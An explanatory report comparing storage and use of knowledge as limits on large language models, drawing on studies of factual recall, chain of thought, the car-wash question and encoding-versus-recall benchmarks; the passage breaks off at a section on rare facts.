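# Whether AI systems are limited more by using knowledge than by storing it

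## What it means to store, recall and use knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The models behind current chat assistants hold far more facts than any person does, yet they still get questions wrong even when they hold every fact the answer needs. A model may fail because it lacks a fact, which is a limit of storage, or because it has the fact but doesn't recall it, combine it with another, or connect it with the question, which is a limit of use. Researchers disagree about which limits models more. The answer matters for how to build better systems and for how long people will have to keep supplying what the systems miss.

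In February 2026, a question spread across social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the person who first posted it had tried four chat assistants, and all four said to walk. In a later test of 53 models, only five consistently gave the right answer, to drive, when the question was repeated. The other 48 had probably learned what a car wash does but did not reliably use that knowledge.

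### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers train a model in stages, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these stages for a family of six open models. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights (also called parameters) and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The model comes to store facts without anyone entering them one by one, because storing what happens at a car wash, for example, improves its predictions of text about car washes.

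According to the K2 Team, pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge. Later stages use more carefully chosen text, and then tasks that a program can score, adjusting the weights to favour whatever succeeded. An influential view holds that this post-training adds little knowledge and mainly changes how the model responds. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) supports much of that view. Simple classifiers could determine from the models' internal states, almost without error, whether a negated statement was true. Several models nevertheless answered badly after pre-training, and post-training fixed their answers. But on another task, distinguishing human from AI-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training can evidently bring a model's answers closer to what it represents or move them further away.

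Once training ends, the model no longer has the text, only the weights. The knowledge held in those weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to anything the model reads in a prompt or looks up. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether the weights of a small early model store facts. They gave the model sentences about subjects such as the location of the Space Needle, scrambled its internal representation of the name so that it no longer produced "Seattle", and then restored single internal states to see which brought the answer back. The decisive states were in the middle of the network, in components called feed-forward modules. They then rewrote the weights of one such module so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of such edits, the altered model gave the new fact 99.8% of the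 time.

Exactly how the weights do this is an open question. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the vector representing a name already contains its attributes, and the feed-forward module only selects the one needed. Those vectors are also learned weights, so the facts are in the weights on either account.

Researchers also disagree about how much information a model can store. Earlier experiments put capacity at about 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter; at 2 bits, 375 billion parameters would hold about 94 gigabytes. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think these figures are too low because the earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little, though their own evidence comes from tiny models and fewer than 50,000 facts. Whatever the capacity, some facts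 require a minimum amount of storage. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that a model cannot work out the year a club was founded by reasoning alone. Even when the possible years are narrowed to about 500, identifying the right one takes about 9 bits, which the model must have stored.

### Why one pass is short and thinking makes it longer

To produce a token, the model sends the text so far through a stack of layers, 61 of them in the largest K2-Horizon model. Each layer computes a new internal state for every position in the text, drawing on the states of earlier positions. A hard question passes through as many layers as an easy one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound on the longest chain of dependent elementary operations in one pass. For Google's Gemma 3 27B the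 bound is 11,662. The architecture fixes almost all of this, and doubling the length of the input adds only 20.

A pass can do a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, and nothing computed in the top layers can reach the bottom ones within the same pass. A model can get around this by writing out intermediate results. Each token it produces becomes input to the next pass, so a written result is available again from the first layer up. Here, "thinking" means text that a model generates before its answer, whether because a prompt asks for it (chain of thought) or because training has made the model do so by default.

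Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can in principle solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In an early experiment described in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a model of 6 billion parameters reached 20.6% accuracy on school mathematics problems with intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without them.

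### Four ways to get the car wash wrong

A car wash can clean only a car that is there, and a person who walks leaves the car at home. Together, these facts rule out walking as the answer to the car-wash question. A model can go wrong at four points in reaching that conclusion.

The model may not have encoded one of the facts. In this report, a model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one where it learned it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for this by giving a model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact and checking whether the model supplies it. A model trained on text from a world without car washes would fail such a test, and no amount of thinking would reliably help.

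A model may also have encoded the fact but fail to recall it, where recall means producing the fact in answer to a question that differs from the context of learning. Such a model could finish a familiar sentence about customers driving into the tunnel but have no answer when someone asks what to bring to a car wash. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced this failure in experiments. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of them, and asked about the other half. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could recite it but scored close to zero on most questions about it. Accuracy rose sharply when the training text had included several wordings or had shuffled the sentences. People have a milder form of this problem. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*,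 describe a man who can immediately say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but has no answer when asked who lives in that apartment.

A model can also recall both facts without combining them. Inference is deriving something new from facts by combining or transforming them. Allen-Zhu and Li test it in a sequel, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), for instance by checking whether a model that has memorised a university ranking can tell which of two universities stands higher. In the car-wash case, a model that recalled the facts but failed to combine them would mention that the car has to be there and still recommend walking. Wu, Xue and colleagues often saw this failure in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). They wrote 1,145 requests with an impossible premise buried among numbers that invite calculation, and in 44% of them the model GLM-5.1 noticed the impossibility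 but carried out the request anyway.

Finally, a model may not recognise that a fact is relevant because nothing in the question points to it. The figure of 50 metres prompts the model to compare distances without considering where the car is. Wu and colleagues retested models that had noticed a problem but complied anyway, and found that they could often state the relevant common sense once the misleading task was removed. The best of their 12 models avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. This figure overstates the everyday problem because the researchers kept the items on which models failed.

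It takes care to distinguish these failures from the outside, and to distinguish failure from success. A model may correctly answer "drive" only because driving is its default. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden obstacle and reverses the sensible choice. With the obstacle removed, the ten models they tested still chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters.

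The border between recall and inference is not sharp. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a continuum between the two, according to how much the model must transform what it retrieves. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who overlooks that a move allows checkmate. The player knows the rules and sees the board, so the trouble is "one of access, not ignorance". By that standard, only a missing fact counts as a failure of storage, while overlooking a consequence of known facts is a failure of use.

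### Which limit is larger

Whether a model is limited more by storing knowledge or by using it depends on which of two hypothetical improvements would raise its performance more on a set of questions. In the first, the model would encode every fact the questions need but use its facts no better than it does now. In the second, it would keep the facts it already has but use them perfectly.

A simple formula makes this precise. Let e be the share of the needed facts that the model has encoded, r the share of encoded facts that it recalls, and s the share of inferences that it gets right. The chance of success on a question that needs n facts is then

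(e × r)ⁿ × s.

The table works this out for two invented models, with s set to 1 so that only storage and recall matter.

| Model | Facts needed | As it stands | With perfect storage | With perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large: e = 0.97, r = 0.70 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Large: e = 0.97, r = 0.70 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Small: e = 0.15, r = 0.70 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Small: e = 0.15, r = 0.70 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.003 |

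Perfect recall would give the large model almost all the possible improvement, while perfect storage would barely help. The gap widens when a question needs several facts, because the model can fail to recall each one. The small model is limited mainly by storage. The numbers are illustrative, but the large model's are close to what Calderon and colleagues measured in frontier models on facts from Wikipedia.

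Weak inference makes use an even bigger limit relative to storage. If the large model got only half its inferences right, its success rate on three-fact questions would be 0.16. Perfect storage would raise that to 0.17, perfect recall alone to 0.46, and perfect recall and inference together to 0.91. In general, perfect use gives a higher success rate than perfect storage whenever e is greater than r × s^(1/n).

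The formula assumes that recalling one fact does not make recalling another more likely, and that encoding and recall are independent. In reality both encoding and recall are worse for rare facts, and a question about an obscure subject tends to need several of them. Suppose that e × r is 0.90 for half the questions and 0.46 for the other half. The average is still 0.68, but success on three-fact questions is 0.41 instead of 0.31. The formula also has no separate term for failing to bring up a relevant fact. Such failures can be counted under r if r is defined as the chance that a fact surfaces when the question needs it, but a test that asks for the fact outright will then overestimate r.

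The value of e depends on the set of questions as well as the model. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Storage could be the larger limit on questions like that, even for a model that has stored nearly all of Wikipedia's better-known facts.

### What people add

When a model falls short, a person often makes up the difference. Human guidance covers anything a person adds after training that changes the result, and it comes in five kinds. For the car wash they might sound like this:

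- Supplying facts: "The car wash down the road has closed."
- Pointing to a relevant fact: "Remember that the car has to be there."
- Choosing the problem or the approach: "Start from what must be true for the car to end up clean."
- Checking: "No, that's wrong."
- Encouraging: "Take your time, you can get this."

A remark adds knowledge in the full sense only when it supplies facts. A model with flawless recall and inference would still need the remark about the closure, but not the other four.

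Pointing a model to a fact it has already encoded is the kind of help most easily mistaken for teaching, because the same sentence can do either. The sentence adds knowledge only if the model had not already encoded the fact. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers have to search, though all of them can spell "dreamt", so the answer gives them a word they already knew. Some philosophers would say that the solver learns something new at that moment, but Elga and Rayo doubt it.

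A person who chooses an approach supplies no fact about cars, but the choice can convey much of their experience of what tends to work. Researchers disagree about whether a general instruction to look for hidden prerequisites helps much. Wu and colleagues report that light prompting closed much of the gap on their benchmark. *The Model Says Walk* required a model to change its answer when the obstacle disappeared, and found a benefit in only one of twelve planned comparisons. This suggests that such prompts partly just make models more cautious.

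Saying only whether an answer is correct adds very little information. Someone who picks the one correct answer out of eight attempts contributes at most three bits, a third of what it takes to store a founding year, but that choice can make a model that is right one time in eight appear always right. A checker who also explains the mistake is starting to point to facts or supply them. Encouragement adds no facts unless it reveals that the problem has a solution.

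## Three views of where the limit lies

Most people who ask which limit is larger give one of three answers. Some think that current models already hold most of the knowledge they need but use it badly. Others think that models still lack much of what a competent person has learned, including methods and experience that nobody has written down. A third group doubts that storing and using knowledge are separate enough to compare. Some people have contributed to more than one of these views. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, asked the question that best motivates the first view and later wrote an essay that supports the second. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has made arguments that support both the first and the third.

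### Use is the limit

The case begins with how much models have stored. For three years Li and a few colleagues have asked new models about an annual hacking contest run by a Linux club at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 three leading models could name challenges from several years in a row. Li calls frontier models "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era". Frontier models have few better-known facts left to store. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts on which Calderon and colleagues tested them.

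This premise is most likely to hold for widely available facts. The contest's organisers publish their solutions, and Wikipedia is commonly included in training data. A detail from a trade manual or a minor court case is less likely to be in the weights, though the first two camps disagree about how much less likely.

People who hold the first view add that models miss conclusions that follow from what they have stored. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reports that Patel asked a scientist why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who co-writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections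 but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 he was less sure, and Patel had still not heard a good answer.

Such connections exist. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published facts but that nobody has drawn because nobody has read the relevant papers together. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Papers on the syndrome discussed thick blood, clumping platelets and overreactive vessels. Papers on dietary fish oil reported that it thins the blood, reduces clumping and makes vessels less reactive. There were some 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and about 1,000 on fish oil, but the two groups of researchers seemed to have no contact. Swanson put the findings together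 and proposed that fish oil might help. He later reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had since run a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

Swanson needed no new fact to form his hypothesis, and a model that had read both sets of papers would have had the same information. But the discovery also required testing the hypothesis. Nobody knew whether the oil worked until the doctors in Albany gave it to patients, and perfect recall and inference over everything published by 1986 would not have settled the question. Patel's imagined cure would need a trial too. Models may have failed to make some of the discoveries he was looking for because they had no laboratory.

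Another explanation for the missing discoveries is that nobody set models to look for them. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points out that a model runs only when someone gives it a task, whereas people's minds keep working in the background and now and then produce an idea about something they had stopped thinking about. Gwern proposes imitating this with a loop in which a program draws two stored items at random, a model tries to find a link between them, and a second model judges whether the link is interesting. The program saves the good links so that later rounds can build on them. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. Gwern estimates, as a rough upper bound, that such a search would make a model 20 times as expensive to run, which few users would pay for an occasional insight. On this account, the missing discoveries are evidence that models use their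 knowledge poorly, but this is partly the fault of the people who decide what to run them on.

In 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which partly answers Patel's question by showing that they can reach conclusions nobody had reached before. But people had already identified those problems and stated them precisely. Patel wanted to know why models don't notice connections that nobody has asked them to look for, and the proof of an old conjecture, however difficult, is weak evidence about that.

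The remaining premise is that a hint can help someone find an answer without adding any fact. The classic evidence comes from experiments on people in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), which used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that attack along several roads at once.

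According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, only 10% of participants solved the tumour puzzle unaided, and 30% solved it after reading a story about an army. With a hint to use the story, 75–92% solved it. The hint gave no new information about tumours, rays or armies, so most of those who failed without it had the idea they needed in recent memory but did not see that it was relevant. Gwern sees something similar in AI models, which come close to real insight when a person gives them the right hint.

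A model that succeeds after a hint may still have been missing something, because a hint can carry a good deal of information without stating a fact. Gick and Holyoak's participants had just read the story, so a reminder narrowed their search only a little. But directing a model to the one useful fact among a million provides about 20 bits, more than twice the 9 bits that fix a club's founding year, and saves the model from having to search for that fact itself. Hints therefore support the first view best when they are vague. Success after "use what you just read" is good evidence of a failure of use, while "consider the effect on blood viscosity" could itself be a piece of expertise.

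### The cognitive core

Karpathy draws the boldest conclusion from the idea that use matters more than storage, arguing that models would be better if they knew less. In an interview that Patel published in October 2025 as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that pre-training gives a model both knowledge and general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. He wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the knowledge while keeping the procedures, which would leave what he calls the "cognitive core". An earlier definition of his, reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, describes a model of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as it can in exchange for capability. In the interview he guessed that a billion parameters might be enough. The model would recognise when it did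 not know a fact and look it up.

Karpathy argues that memory hinders models in two ways. First, it takes up room. He says that most of the internet text models train on is junk, and that developers have to build very large models mainly to compress it. Second, memory interferes with thinking. In an example Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy was writing nanochat, a small program with an unusual design, and coding models kept misunderstanding it because they remembered so many conventional programs. Models can also recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training. Karpathy regards people's inability to do this as an advantage, because it forces them to learn general patterns instead.

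The nanochat example is weaker than it looks. A model that writes ordinary code when the programmer wants unusual code gives too little weight to its context. Removing its memory of ordinary code might fix that, but so might better judgement about when that memory applies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, makes roughly this reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He doesn't accept that knowledge tends to get in the way, and thinks that a version of himself with the same abstract intelligence and far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb".

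Evidence from small models is mixed. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, notes that larger models have generally been better at everything, including solving problems elegantly and staying coherent over a long task, not just recalling facts. But Patel observed in the interview that gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, far outperforms the original GPT-4, which he estimated at more than a trillion. Models clearly now need fewer parameters to reach a given level of skill, but nobody has shown that they can keep that skill with almost no knowledge. Karpathy doesn't want to remove that much. He said a model that had to look everything up could not think in its head, so it should keep a basic curriculum and lose only the esoteric facts. His view is therefore closer to his critics' than the slogan suggests, and they disagree mainly about how large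 the curriculum has to be.

### The larger lack is in what models have learned

Supporters of the second view can deny that storage is nearly complete. Wikipedia covers what many people care about, but professional work depends on details that interest few people. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built a test of such knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, medicine, business and software. For example, models must give the energy content of coke made from bituminous coal to one decimal place. They answer without searching or using other tools, and are told to admit ignorance rather than guess (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so admitting ignorance counts the same as a mistake. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%.

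Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive association between size and accuracy on this test among open models, whose sizes are public. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), places two of the largest, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, at the top of that group. Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of Artificial Analysis, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that accuracy follows total parameter count more closely than anything else the company measures. However, larger models did not consistently give fewer wrong answers when they lacked the right one, so size does not reliably make models better at recognising what they don't know.

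Evidence from mixture-of-experts models suggests that bigger models do better here because they store more, not because they compute more. Many large models have this design, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token. Total parameters determine how much such a model can store, while active parameters largely determine how much it computes per token. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy correlates with total parameters but not with active parameters. Li found a similar pattern on a separate set of obscure facts, where total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation among such models and active parameters for 41%.

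Li's wider comparison covers 93 open models, the largest about 12,000 times the size of the smallest. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* objected that an early version's scoring favored small models and that about a tenth of its questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, but called the basic idea solid. The current version drops that scoring rule and 89 of the 1,400 questions.

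The best scores have climbed quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed a top accuracy of 67%. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports 68% on the harder set for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest thinking setting. The next setting down scored 67%, so the extra thinking added almost nothing. That fits the second view, since thinking cannot supply a figure the model never stored. But Anthropic does not disclose its models' sizes, and the improvement since 2025 could have come from better data or better recall as well as from size.

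Neither test separates storage from recall, which is the first camp's best answer. A model that has encoded the figure for coke but cannot produce it gets the same score as one that never encoded it. Calderon and colleagues found that models had encoded rare Wikipedia facts almost as often as popular ones, but that the gap in recall was wider. Some of the knowledge that seems to be missing on the Artificial Analysis test may therefore be encoded but not recalled. Nobody can say how much without testing encoding on the same professional questions.

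#### Expertise that nobody has published

Much of the knowledge people use at work is never published. Hill-Smith said in January 2026 that he had never sent an email drafted by a chatbot. An email worth sending usually depends on earlier correspondence, meeting notes and internal company files, none of which are in the public text used to train a model. Other expertise isn't written down anywhere. Karpathy mentions radiologists, whose jobs Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected to disappear. Computer vision has become very good at reading scans, but radiologists also deal with patients and handle many miscellaneous tasks in a hospital, and their numbers have grown.

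The obvious remedy for missing private facts is to give the model access to them. Hill-Smith had already connected chatbots to his email, notes and company databases, and they produced useful data analysis, although he added that the arrangement barely worked. If an assistant fails because it lacks a file, training it to know more would be an odd solution. The argument is much stronger for skills that experts can't put into words, because there is no file to hand over. It is hard to say how common such skills are in the work people want from AI. Experts write down more than they used to, and model developers can pay them to demonstrate the rest.

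#### Events after training

A model's weights also contain nothing about events after its training data ends. The Artificial Analysis test barely measures this gap, since fewer than 2% of its original questions depended on information first published in 2025. Most chat assistants now search the web to fill the gap.

Searching requires some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a request about "MCP", which in current software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve material on the wrong subject. A model can also fail to search at all because it has no reason to suspect that something has changed. Still, knowing what a term refers to takes far less storage than knowing everything published about it. The example shows that a model needs a good overview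 of a field, which is compatible with Karpathy's basic curriculum, but it gives little support to the idea that the model must store the field's contents.

#### Methods that a model never learned

When a model reasons badly, it may lack a method. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) made this idea prominent. The researchers estimated how strongly individual training documents had influenced two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, when they answered factual questions and simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but usually not to the mathematical problems. Instead, the documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to solve a problem of that type, with a formula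 or a piece of code, and the same document often influenced the answers to many problems of one type.

If models reason by applying procedures learned from text, a model trained on too few demonstrations of a procedure will seem unable to reason when it actually hasn't been taught the procedure. The experiment covered only small models and easy mathematics, so it can't show that every failure of reasoning has this cause. But it is evidence that models store procedures as well as facts.

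Li's later work indicates that newer models need less room for procedures but about as much as before for facts. Earlier research had found that the skill developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests. If facts compressed at that rate, newer models in Li's sample should have gained 0.0129 in accuracy per month over older ones of the same size. Li estimated a gain of 0.0013, which could not be distinguished from zero. A large model that lacks a procedure therefore seems rarely to have run out of space for it. The cause is more likely to be its training, which developers can change without building a bigger model.

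Missing procedures also don't explain why a model sometimes has the method but doesn't apply it. In those cases, a light prompt should be enough to correct the answer, but the two car-wash studies have conflicting results on whether it is. Both explanations may be right for different models.

#### Experience that does not last

The last premise is that models do not learn from their work. In June 2025, Patel published an essay on why he expected progress to take somewhat longer than some of his guests did. New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes its opening. Patel argued that large companies were slow to use AI because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", not because their managers were stodgy. He thought LLMs lacked certain fundamental capabilities, above all the ability to learn from the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first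 week and indispensable after a year, but a model starts every session from the same weights. Gwern compares this to amnesia and knows of no person with that condition who has produced a major new idea.

Patel's conversation with Karpathy helps explain why models can seem to learn quickly within a session yet retain nothing afterward. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text. When it reads a prompt, it builds up about 320 kilobytes of internal state per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory. Everything a colleague explains to the model goes into working memory, not into the weights, and does not carry over to the next session.

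Developers partly work around this by having agents write notes and reread them later. An article in Understanding AI argued that models seem unable to form new hunches about information they encounter in use. A commenter on the article contrasted such notes with retraining a model on everything it has accumulated, which the commenter expects to produce deeper connections. Notes can preserve a customer's preferences or the cause of last week's error, but it is less clear whether they can preserve the feel for a job that a person acquires. How much of Patel's argument holds depends on whether they can. If good notes are enough, the agent already has the information it needs, and the remaining problem is finding the relevant notes.

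### The contrast itself is unsound

The third view is that the argument between the first two rests on a false division. Facts and methods share the same weights. Wang and colleagues review studies suggesting that a network's lower and middle layers often support factual associations, while upper layers matter more for some multi-step and arithmetic problems, but they add that these findings do not imply a strict separation. Training text also mixes facts and methods. In a 2024 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the data. He concluded that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because a capable model is needed to rewrite the text in a form that teaches thinking more directly. A year later he described learning facts and becoming intelligent as unrelated effects of pre-training. The two statements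 are compatible only if the effects are separable in principle but, for now, come from the same documents.

Facts and skills can be distinct even though a model stores both in the same weights, and Li's results suggest that they are. If newer models keep fitting more skill, but no more facts, into the same number of parameters, the two must differ in a way that matters to anyone deciding what to build.

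A better argument starts from the tasks. A typical science question requires a model to recall a fact and then apply it, and a good score doesn't show which part was hard. Whether a question calls for recall or inference also depends as much on the model and its training data as on the question, so it can change as people write more. In 1986, Swanson had to infer the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. A current model can recall it, because it has become the standard example in articles about him. Similarly, many psychology textbooks give the solution to Duncker's tumour problem, so the problem would now be a poor test of whether a model notices analogies.

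This makes measurement difficult, but it is still possible to compare the two limits when every task requires both storing knowledge and using it. The formula in the previous section multiplies encoding, recall and inference together, and it can still be used to determine which improvement would help most.

The most serious reply from defenders of the third view is that the comparison assumes someone could improve storage without changing use, or the reverse, and training may not allow this. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, for example, the reworded biographies added no facts but made the models far better at answering questions. The extra text changed how the weights held the facts, and therefore how well the models could use them. Training may never produce a model with perfect storage and unchanged recall.

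Researchers can get around this to some extent without training anything. They can put the missing facts into the prompt and count the errors that remain, or test separately whether a model has encoded a fact, as attempts to distinguish storage from use by measurement generally do. The first method is flawed because it removes three possible causes of failure at once. The model no longer has to store the fact or recall it, and the fact's presence in the prompt strongly suggests that it is relevant. If the model then succeeds, the experimenter can't tell which change mattered.

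The third view is most convincing for procedures. A model that knows a car wash needs a car but never checks what a plan requires may be missing a habit that other models have learned, or it may be failing to use what it knows. It seems to make no difference which description we choose. But the distinction is clear enough for a founding year or the energy content of coke, because the weights either allow the model to reproduce the figure in a familiar context or they don't.

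### The factual questions on which the views part

Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. The rest concerns matters of fact, on which the views lead to different expectations.

- **When a model gets a fact wrong, had it encoded that fact?** On Wikipedia facts the leading models usually had. If the same is true of specialist questions like those on the Artificial Analysis test, the second view loses its best measurements. If it isn't, larger models and better data still have a great deal to offer.
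- **How much does thinking recover?** Text that a model writes for itself brings in no outside information. Facts that appear only after thinking were either in the weights already or derivable from other things that were.
- **Can models combine two facts that no document has combined for them?** Swanson's case shows that this can matter. A model that recalls each fact reliably and still misses the conclusion has a problem with use that more reading will not obviously cure.
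- **What goes wrong when the model has every fact in front of it?** The first view predicts that many errors will remain and the second that most will go, apart from those caused by missing methods.
- **What did people contribute to AI's recent discoveries?** Supplying unpublished knowledge would favour the second view. Pointing to known results or telling a model to keep going would favour the first, with the reservation that a well-chosen pointer can contain a lot of expertise.
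- **Does the gap between a model and a human colleague widen with time on the job?** If Patel's essay is right, the two may start level, and the person will pull ahead over weeks and months. If the trouble is mainly recall and inference, most of the gap should be there on the first day.

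## Is the fact stored when the answer is wrong?

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. A model that can't identify the band that debuted there may never have encoded the fact, or may have encoded it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these failures, and found that leading models had usually encoded the facts they got wrong. This is the best direct evidence that models are limited more by using knowledge than by storing it, at least for well-documented facts, although part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the researchers defined their terms.

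### How the test works

The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia. One describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers cut the passage off just before Paterson's name and let the model continue. Chat models sometimes continue a passage in another sensible way, so the researchers also replaced the last sentence with a question asking for the bassist's name. A model counted as having encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable answers were right on either task. It had to answer without thinking, so that it couldn't work out the name from other facts.

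To test whether the model knew the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the passage's order and asked for the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians. The other two gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. One question in each pair stayed close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other was worded as a person might type it. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. Models took this test both with and without thinking.

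The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two test encoding, four test knowing, and four are multiple-choice versions of the knowing questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, starting from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search showed that any of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, giving about 4.5 million answers.

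Each fact falls into one of five profiles for each model. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
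| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What the models had stored

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% and 12%, respectively. Of the facts they still got wrong after thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded about 87% and GPT-5 about 75%. For facts like these, perfect recall would help both models far more than perfect storage.

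In Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access.

That conclusion depends on expressing both failures as shares of all the facts. A model can't fail to recall a fact it never encoded, so the smallest Gemma had few opportunities for recall failure. Larger Gemma models were much better at recall as well as storage. Of the facts each model had encoded, the share it could recall directly rose from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Recall failures still increased because the larger models had encoded far more facts, and by 27 billion parameters recall failures outnumbered encoding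 failures.

#### Rare facts

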